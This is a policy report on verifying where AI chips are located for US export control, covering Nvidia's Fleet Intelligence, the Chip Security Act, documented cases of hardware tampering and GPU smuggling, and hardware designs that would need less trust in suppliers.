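In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that let customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. The tool could also indicate which country the chips were in. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

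Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that the company later required cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so as of early December the announcement was not evidence that any checks had been completed.

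Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists three functions that Nvidia had advertised in May: customers can see all their GPUs worldwide in one view, monitor the machines' health, and check the GPUs' integrity using cryptography. The service is free and managed by Nvidia, and the software is available as an open-source project. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system estimates location from data the servers report about themselves and from communication delays, which are the basis of ping-based location verification.

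The information goes to the customer first. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia does not mention a direct feed from the chips to BIS in its announcement. If BIS sees only what a customer presents at an audit, it has to trust that the customer enrolled every chip, or compare the customer's list of enrolled chips with Nvidia's sales records.

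Because the software is open source, outside programmers can check what it collects from a customer's machines. The code does not show how Nvidia's own servers process the measurements, or how often those servers place a chip in the wrong country. The integrity check has the same limits as any other attestation that depends on Nvidia's keys and certificates. Outsiders must therefore largely take Nvidia's word that the tool is "secure".

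Nvidia says the trial covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a substantial number but a small part of the market. Nvidia reportedly ships about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, or 100,000 in roughly six weeks.

The requirement also applies to a particular kind of customer. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. A company that plans to disappear may never become a cloud provider or install monitoring software. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customer sites after delivery, which could catch some of these cases if inspectors arrive before the chips leave.

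Honest resellers may have reason to cooperate. In November 2026 BIS introduced a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers at higher risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the new rules would slow down business with customers who had already passed background checks.

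### CSET's case for an outside operator

Two months before Nvidia's announcement, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assesses ways to check chips' locations for export enforcement. It compares the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They include ping-based checks, other ways of locating a chip remotely, inventory software, inspections by video or post, and in-person visits.

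CSET preferred a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Inspections are the main alternative to pings, which are cheap to repeat, but they cost more for what they achieve and become harder to keep up as the number of chips grows. They are useful for follow-up because an inspector can see whether the machine that answered a ping is really in the room.

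The results are leads for investigators, not proof of smuggling. CSET expects such a system to help enforcement by producing these leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that significant shortcomings limit the system's effectiveness and net value, and that the policy debate has paid too little attention to them.

Location checks are limited partly by their accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so it covers 32 km and back in 0.32 milliseconds. An extra delay of that length anywhere on the route adds 20 miles to the calculated distance. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish a data centre in northern Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, or to show which of two neighbouring buildings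 contains the chip.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had been more optimistic, estimating that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes another estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so the two estimates can't both describe the full cost of the same system. Using existing servers would be cheaper, and a demonstration with H100s ran on servers rented from Google. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 420 H100s at $30,000 each. The servers look affordable, but investigating the leads they produce would take inspectors, and BIS has few.

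CSET also recommends making a single entity responsible for noticing missing chips. It would know where each chip is supposed to be and check its location, even after a resale. A chip may pass through several owners, and each could otherwise assume that another was keeping track. The entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, could lose a large customer by reporting that the customer had moved its chips, and the report might also embarrass Nvidia. An outside operator would have less reason to overlook a late reply or to blame a missing one on a network fault.

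The following table compares Fleet Intelligence with CSET's proposal.

| Task | Fleet Intelligence | CSET's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Providing the chip's key and firmware | Nvidia | Still the chip designer |
| Running the servers | Nvidia, as a managed service | A third party certified by BIS |
| Knowing where each chip should be | Customers, for BIS audits | One entity responsible for the chip through every resale |
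| Following up | Nvidia's visits to customer sites | Physical inspections to investigate leads |

An outside operator would protect the US government from a biased report but not from a copied key or faulty firmware. It would also do little for a foreign owner who distrusts the US government, because BIS would choose the operator. Two rival governments would have to agree on a different operator, or each run its own landmarks.

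CSET wants regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, so that the industry can develop and test several. BIS could then mandate the best one or keep the choice open.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The most recent full text of the Chip Security Act is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered in June 2026. This text would allow advanced data-centre chips to go to a foreign country only with a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern.

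The term covers much more than circuits and firmware. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- another method that shows with significant confidence that the chip has not been diverted.

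The bill calls the statements in the second option "attestations", but they come from a company, not a chip. An American cloud company with data centres abroad might satisfy the law this way without timing any replies, if it kept secure and continuous control of its chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. Depending on how Commerce writes the rules, an owner could know the date of an inspection and arrange for the right chips to be present.

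The main deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Time after enactment | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring mechanisms |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

Commerce could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after completing an assessment, so any that follow from the first assessment might not arrive until four years after enactment. The original bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms, according to Transformer. At the current rate, Nvidia would ship more than 860,000 Rubin GPUs during the one-year wait, though many would stay in the United States, where the requirements would not apply.

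Commerce would also have considerable freedom to decide how strict to be. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June version required it only to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

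The bill only partly settles who is responsible, leaving Commerce to write the rules and clarify who must follow them. Foundries would be exempt unless they also designed the chip, so for Nvidia's chips the duty could fall on Nvidia but not on TSMC, which manufactures them. Commerce could still require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing a chip to supply information for a record of its location and user. According to CSIS, the version introduced in 2025 would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text says only that the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks and signs of tampering.

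Exempting foundries makes sense if the only danger is smuggling after sale, but it means the first mechanisms would not test whether the chip was made correctly. The bill also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, so a ping-based scheme would probably use the keys already in the chips, along with any risks created when those keys were provisioned. The definition excludes ordinary CPUs and network-switch chips, which matters little for counting GPUs but would leave a gap in any check on how the machines were used.

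Nvidia has objected most publicly to switches that could disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company argued that hackers could use them too.

A ping-based location check needs no kill switch, because a chip that fails to answer in time can keep working while somebody investigates. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, nothing in the section may be interpreted as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a chip to a permitted area). This is narrower than the explicit ban on kill switches described in *The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page campaigning for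 the bill. The clause would not stop a manufacturer from adding a switch voluntarily, and another clause preserves Commerce's other export-control powers. A foreign buyer would therefore still depend on Nvidia's promise and on the firmware Nvidia chooses to sign.

### The bill's progress by December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the official record, shows that the bill was introduced on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the congressional action list reproduced on wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0 and is better evidence. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), confirms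 that the committee ordered the bill reported that day, which sends it to the full House but does not mean that the House has passed it.

CBO estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, if Congress provided the money. The estimate excludes what chipmakers and their customers might spend on compliance.

Supporters then tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks' office as *Tech* (2026) reported that Senate leaders would include it in a package of amendments. In October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) noted that the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only the Armed Services Committee. The House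 vote on the defence bill does not show that the Chip Security Act itself had passed.

In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's package. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers wanted in the final defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was therefore close to a possible vote in early December but was not yet law.

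### The dispute over feasibility

The bill limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. If ping-based checks were not considered feasible by then, companies could argue that Commerce had no power to demand them. The dispute about what current chips can do may therefore affect how strong the law is as well as whether it passes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill since 2025. That July, it joined other industry groups in asking for a full technical review before any legislation, and warned of high costs for little benefit. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

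Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor who has designed chips, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the safeguards. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said they never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

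Foster supports the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations he describes, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But he made a similar technical claim to Reuters before the bill was introduced, saying that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. The H100 demonstration and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence are further evidence that basic location checks are feasible.

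The stronger part of the SIA's objection is that the system is "untested." A demonstration with cooperative owners can show that a chip signs its replies and that a server can time them, but not how often the system would raise false alarms across millions of chips or how it would perform against an owner trying to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence could provide some of this evidence if Nvidia published its error rates or let an outside group test it.

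Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips are inside servers that may be part of complicated and opaque systems, and that a chip's location means little without context. The first objection is less serious for ping-based checks, since the chip signs with its own key whatever server it is in. The second is sound, because a GPU can stay in a permitted data centre while a customer in a restricted country uses it over the internet, and no location check would detect this. Commerce issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026 for this reason.

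Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year that goes beyond location checks and requires licences for operating advanced GPUs. He described a similar idea to Reuters in 2025, when he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Such a rule would disable unlicensed chips, and Nvidia says its chips should not contain that power.

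## Reported cases of tampering, suspected backdoors and diversion

Nvidia has said that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches, but foreign customers have little means of checking. The credibility of such assurances depends partly on what suppliers and governments have done in the past. Few relevant cases are public, and most concern older equipment or smuggling. This section treats a case as established if someone responsible for it has admitted it or if authentic documents or hardware support it. It treats all other claims as allegations, even those made by a government or a respected newspaper.

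### Compromised vendors, deliveries and keys

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, whose governments used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. Journalists had obtained internal histories from both agencies. The BND sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The owners made sure they could read messages from many of the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the arrangement since 1993.

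Crypto AG is an established case of a dishonest designer and vendor. Its deception stayed largely secret for half a century, although customers had the machines in their own buildings. Some customers were suspicious, and Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months but, according to the CIA's history, soon resumed buying its equipment. The company was based in neutral Switzerland, but this did not protect its customers, because its real owners were foreign and hidden. A Verifier who prefers chips from neutral countries would therefore have to find out who controls the suppliers as well as where they are.

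A third party can also alter an honest vendor's product on its way to the customer. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked an internal agency newsletter from 2010 that the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. The newsletter describes how the NSA intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to foreign targets, added surveillance implants and sent the packages on. A photograph published with it shows staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of such equipment. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations, if the reports were true, would undermine confidence in the industry.

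The evidence for these interceptions is the NSA's own leaked description, not a customer's discovery of an implant in a router. It is strong evidence that the interceptions happened, but not of how often. The case also gives Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 a reason to distrust the required inspection in the United States.

In 2015, the news site The Intercept also reported, based on Snowden's files, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had stolen large numbers of secret keys from Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, the small chips that identify a phone to its network. Gemalto investigated and concluded that the agencies had probably attacked its office networks but could not have taken keys on a massive scale. The attack is therefore close to established, but the size of the theft is disputed. A thief with copied keys could decode phone traffic without touching the cards, and key injection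 creates the same weakness in an AI chip.

### The Supermicro report

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had placed tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro. The alleged tampering took place at subcontractors' factories in China and affected almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the report also named the US Department of Defense as a user of the boards.

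Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed people. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied the report, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021.

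Neither article came with an altered board or laboratory test results. That counts heavily against the original report, because an extra component on a motherboard is far larger than a changed cell inside a processor. An inspector could also compare the board with its design without destroying it. If altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, one would probably have become public in the eight years since. A smaller operation against one or two customers is harder to rule out. The case remains an allegation that everyone accused has denied, and according to Semiconductor Engineering, most reports of hardware backdoors end similarly.

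### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

China made a similar accusation about an AI chip in July 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, for the Chinese market. A few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks". According to CSIS, the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their users' locations or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had any backdoor.

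Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. The regulators asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but did not release a test result or identify a suspicious circuit or piece of firmware. Nvidia responded with statements, but did not open the H20's design or firmware to public inspection.

Part of the dispute may be about the difference between what a chip does and what someone could make it do. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, which already contains the kind of key that a location check needs. An expert could therefore accurately say that Nvidia might be able to locate such a chip with new software, without suggesting that the company had hidden anything in it. Chinese regulators may still find that capability unacceptable, but that is a different complaint from alleging a secret backdoor.

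Sales suffered even though nobody had proved the allegation. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia later told investors that its H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025 were insignificant. The United States then approved exports of the more powerful H200, but these also started slowly. In July 2026, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August, one licence at a time. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

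The backdoor allegation does not account for all of this. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, which James describes as already dominating the Chinese market, and US licensing also caused delays. But the H20 dispute shows that a government can act on a suspicion about foreign hardware without first finding a fault. Any agreement that relies on one side's chips would have to allow for that possibility.

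### TSMC chips in Huawei products

A foundry can also make a chip exactly as ordered but be wrong about who the customer is. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

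The teardown establishes that silicon from TSMC reached a Huawei product, but the number of chips involved is less certain. CSIS gives a figure of more than two million, but this is an allegation about what Huawei obtained through front companies, and some of those chips may have been unusable. No public evidence suggests that TSMC altered the chips or knew where they were going. The failure was in checking the customer's identity, so an inspector who compared the processor with its layout file would have found no fault.

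The case is a serious problem for Shavit's plan to count chips as they leave the foundry, because the register could list the wrong owner even if the count were accurate. One of Shavit's examples was a training run that would occupy 314 H100s for a year. Even if each of the two million chips had only a tenth of an H100's speed, together they would match 200,000 H100s, enough for more than 600 such runs a year. A register would therefore need to record who finally controls the chips as well as who ordered them.

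Governments can misjudge buyers too. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes an investigation into two approved customers, which found empty offices, unknown addresses and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. These are reported findings, not court judgments, but they suggest that licences are unreliable when the checks on buyers are weak.

### Smuggled Nvidia systems

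Nvidia long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China. On 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent 11 hours in a closed-door interview with two House committees. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had reached China, according to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026). On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips inside. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement.

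Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang blamed the smuggling of chips to China on a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which combine them with other firms' parts and sell the finished systems to data centres and cloud providers. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are "sources of leakages" along the way. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* (CBS News) reports that he expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers do not send the chips to China.

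The admission is credible because it contradicts what Nvidia had said before and may bring the company stricter rules. The claim about where the smuggling happens calls for more caution because it places the fault as far from Nvidia as possible. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said only that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

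One court case involves a company closer to Nvidia than Huang's description would suggest. In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The case concerns servers with Nvidia chips and has no connection to the implants Bloomberg alleged in 2018. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) values the scheme at $2.5 billion and notes that Supermicro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denied the charges against him. Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips, so if prosecutors prove their case against Liaw, the failure will have occurred at one of Nvidia's direct customers.

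Other cases were still only accusations in early December. The US Department of Justice announced the indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a California technology company, for allegedly sending servers to China through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*).

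Senators asked most about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Huang said that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia says that the government never formally told it to stop, so its decision was voluntary. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

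Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would buy about 26,000 H100s at $30,000 each, but the real number of chips is probably lower because newer ones cost more. The imports show that a vendor cannot keep its chips from a customer by refusing to deal with it, because the customer can get them through other sellers. They do not prove that any chips went to China, or even that the purchases were illegal, since Megaspeed was not on the Entity List.

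Nvidia's own inspections had limits too. Huang said computers often stay in their boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, and that Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A chip in a box cannot respond to a ping, so a location check could not have shown where the chips were during that time. CSIS adds that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so many chips that do not respond would be legitimate. Fleet Intelligence might have detected some of the chips once they were running, but Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would accept it.

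None of these smuggling schemes required anyone to alter a chip or copy a key, so attestation alone would not have exposed them. A smuggled GPU is genuine and would sign a correct report about its identity and firmware whether its data centre was in Shanghai or Singapore.

The total number of smuggled chips is unknown. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. CSIS cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. The estimate may include some legal purchases, because Nvidia designed such chips for legal sale in China.

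### Which layers have documented failures

Some stages of the supply chain have more reported cases than others. In the table, "public evidence" means what outsiders have been able to examine or read, which determines how far a Verifier can rely on each case.

| Layer | Case | Status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer and vendor | Crypto AG | Established | Agencies' internal histories, Swiss inquiry |
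| Designer and firmware signer | Nvidia H20 | Alleged and denied | Statements from both sides |
| Foundry | Trojan in a commercial chip | No confirmed case | None |
| Foundry's customer checks | TSMC silicon in a Huawei product | Established, but the scale is alleged | Teardown of the product |
| Provisioning | Gemalto | Attack probable, scale disputed | Leaked files, company's investigation |
| Board assembly | Supermicro implants | Alleged and denied | Unnamed witnesses |
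| Delivery | Intercepted network equipment | Established by leaked files | Newsletter and photograph |
| Resale | Servers linked to Supermicro | Established for one contractor | Guilty plea |
| Resale | Megaspeed | Alleged and denied | Import records, testimony |

Inspectors played little part in most of these discoveries. Leaks exposed Crypto AG and the NSA's interceptions, while investigators and journalists tracked the smuggled servers. TechInsights did find the TSMC processor by taking a product apart, but it only had to identify which factory had made the chip, which is much easier than finding a few malicious cells among billions of transistors.

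The table lists no foundry cases, and Hensoldt Cyber's 2026 study likewise found no confirmed Trojan outside research. John Hallman, who managed security products at the design-software company Siemens EDA, told Semiconductor Engineering a few years earlier that there were "no documented cases" in any open forum of anyone maliciously implanting a backdoor. He called this "the party line" and added that hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies.

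How much reassurance the missing reports provide depends on how likely a foundry Trojan would be to become public. Suppose *p* is the probability that some foundry has inserted one, judged before looking at the public record, and *r* is the probability that the public would know if it had. If no report exists, the probability falls to:

*p* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *p* × *r*)

A Trojan becomes public only if somebody examines an affected chip, recognises the change and publishes the finding. If these steps have chances of 10, 50 and 50 per cent, *r* is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. A Verifier who started with *p* at 20 per cent and saw no public reports would then lower it only to 19.6 per cent. If *r* were 90 per cent, the same lack of reports would lower *p* to about 2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but there are good reasons to think that *r* is low.

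Few people have looked for deliberate flaws in chips. Matthew Hicks, a hardware-security researcher at Virginia Tech, told Semiconductor Engineering that when he first presented his work to manufacturers, they laughed and asked why anyone would do such a thing. Examining a whole advanced chip is also slow and destructive. Even when a flaw is found, it can be hard to tell whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Maarten Bron of the security firm Riscure said that Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor vulnerabilities, could be described either as unforeseen results of design choices or as backdoors. Hicks's laboratory has also built Trojans that activate on one system but not on another with the same chip, so a second laboratory might be unable to confirm a discovery.

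Flashbots infers from past betrayals by hardware suppliers that undetected malicious hardware is probably in use today. The precedents give more reason to suspect vendors and deliveries than foundries. A foundry that tampered with a customer's chips would risk its whole business, and TSMC has many large customers to lose. An attacker may not need the foundry's help, since Hicks considers it much easier to plant a Trojan in a licensed block or in the design code. Foundry Trojans may therefore be rare so far, rather than just undetected. Hicks expects attackers to try the design stage first and turn to foundries as companies secure the easier targets.

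## Designs and oversight arrangements that need less trust in suppliers

Securing one supplier after another may only lead attackers to target whichever remaining supplier is easiest to corrupt. Several groups have instead tried to reduce the number of firms that could deceive a Verifier without another firm's help. Their evidence comes from specifications, small prototypes and past government programmes, and nobody has yet combined these into a working system for AI chips.

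### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Aarne and Petrie's guarantee processor is part of a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the design study, which appeared in April 2025. The guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip it monitors, and a secure enclosure protects both from the owner.

The protection the enclosure must provide depends on the agreement. Petrie and Aarne (2025, *Part II*) consider tamper evidence sufficient if the chips only have to report their past activity, because an owner who opened many enclosures would leave many traces. If the agreement includes a promise about future use, the enclosure must permanently disable the AI chip before an attacker can remove the checks or extract the keys.

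In the strongest version, called an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the path that carries data into and out of the AI chip, so it can check the work without relying on what happens inside the chip. One way to build an interlock is to replace the network interface controller, the component that connects the AI chip to others. A third party might be able to do this without the chip designer's help, which matters if the Verifier distrusts the designer.

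Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the checks.

| Where the checks go | Help needed from the chip's designer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI chip or on its circuit board | A great deal | Best security and access to data | Cannot be added to existing chips |
| In a retrofitted part | Less | Works with existing chips | Easier to disconnect, and needs its own secure supply chain |
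| In firmware | A great deal, because the firmware needs a signature | Quick to deploy | Depends on the security already in the chip |
| In software on the servers' CPUs | Little | Simplest for outsiders to build | Easier to change or replace than firmware |

The first option would take longest. They estimate one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027, so they concentrate on faster routes.

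As a rough guide, they suggest that AI developers could tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. For a $30,000 H100, that means $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000.

At least in its interlock version, FlexHEG would greatly reduce reliance on the AI chip's designer and foundry, but the Verifier would still have to trust the firms that design, make and install the guarantee processor and its enclosure. The study mentions a prototype that measures power use, but the full system was still a plan in April 2025. A related Oxford project expected to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*.

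### What an open design leaves unproved

A smaller processor is easier to inspect, but inspectors also need its design, and Bellemare notes that the designs of commercial secure processors are not open. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial designs usually assume weaker attackers than a treaty would face, and that competition pushes companies to release chips before testing them thoroughly. They prefer an open-source project with enough funding for patient expert review, and name OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising examples.

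OpenTitan is a root-of-trust chip design. Anyone can read the code that describes its circuits, along with its firmware, documentation and tests. Caliptra offers similar access to a root-of-trust block that designers can build into a larger chip, such as a GPU or server CPU. Outsiders can therefore look for a hidden way to read the key, check how the chip decides which firmware to accept, and show others exactly where any flaw they find is.

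A published design reduces the need to trust the designer, but it cannot show what a foundry made. Someone could introduce a change at any stage between the public code and the finished chip. The German imaging tests covered only the last stage, from layout to chip. Baker and colleagues list the full comparison, from a scanned chip back to the code that describes it, as an open research problem.

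Because these designs are small, they are more practical to image and formally verify, but neither method would show whether the provisioner had copied the key.

Publishing a design openly gives less assurance about the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie consider physical defences a less established science than cryptography and harder to verify formally. They therefore suggest adapting existing open designs for the guarantee processor's logic and firmware, but having rival states develop the enclosure together from scratch and justify each design choice to one another.

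### Moving firmware approval away from the vendor

An open processor will still need updates, and whoever approves them could approve a version that stops checking. Petrie and Aarne point out that different manufacturers make the components on an accelerator and sign those components' firmware, so a Verifier might be able to work with one of them if the main designer refused to help.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier take over firmware approval, which would stop the vendor from releasing dishonest firmware on its own. But the Verifier could then approve firmware that spied on the Prover's models. FlexHEG accepts an update only when enough members of an agreed group have authorised it, so neither side has full control. Different types of update could need different approvers.

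If *m* of *n* approvers must agree to an update, a dishonest group needs *m* members to approve a harmful one and *n* − *m* + 1 to block a useful one.

| Approval rule | Members needed to force an update | Members needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two governments | 2 | 1 |
| Three of five approvers | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five approvers | 4 | 2 |

The first rule best protects two rival governments from each other, but either could block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting. Aarne and Petrie discuss limiting how long each update remains valid, with a basic set of rules for the device to fall back on.

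Approvers must also be able to check the firmware they approve. If the vendor showed them only a finished firmware file, a dozen signatures might add little assurance beyond the vendor's own. Each approver would need the source code and a way to confirm that it compiles to exactly the file the chip will run.

Software projects already use shared approval, but no major AI chipmaker is known to have given a foreign government a role in approving its firmware. Shared approval may also have to wait for new hardware, because a chip that stores the vendor's public key in unchangeable memory will keep accepting the vendor's signature whatever the two governments agree.

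### Joint oversight of the factory

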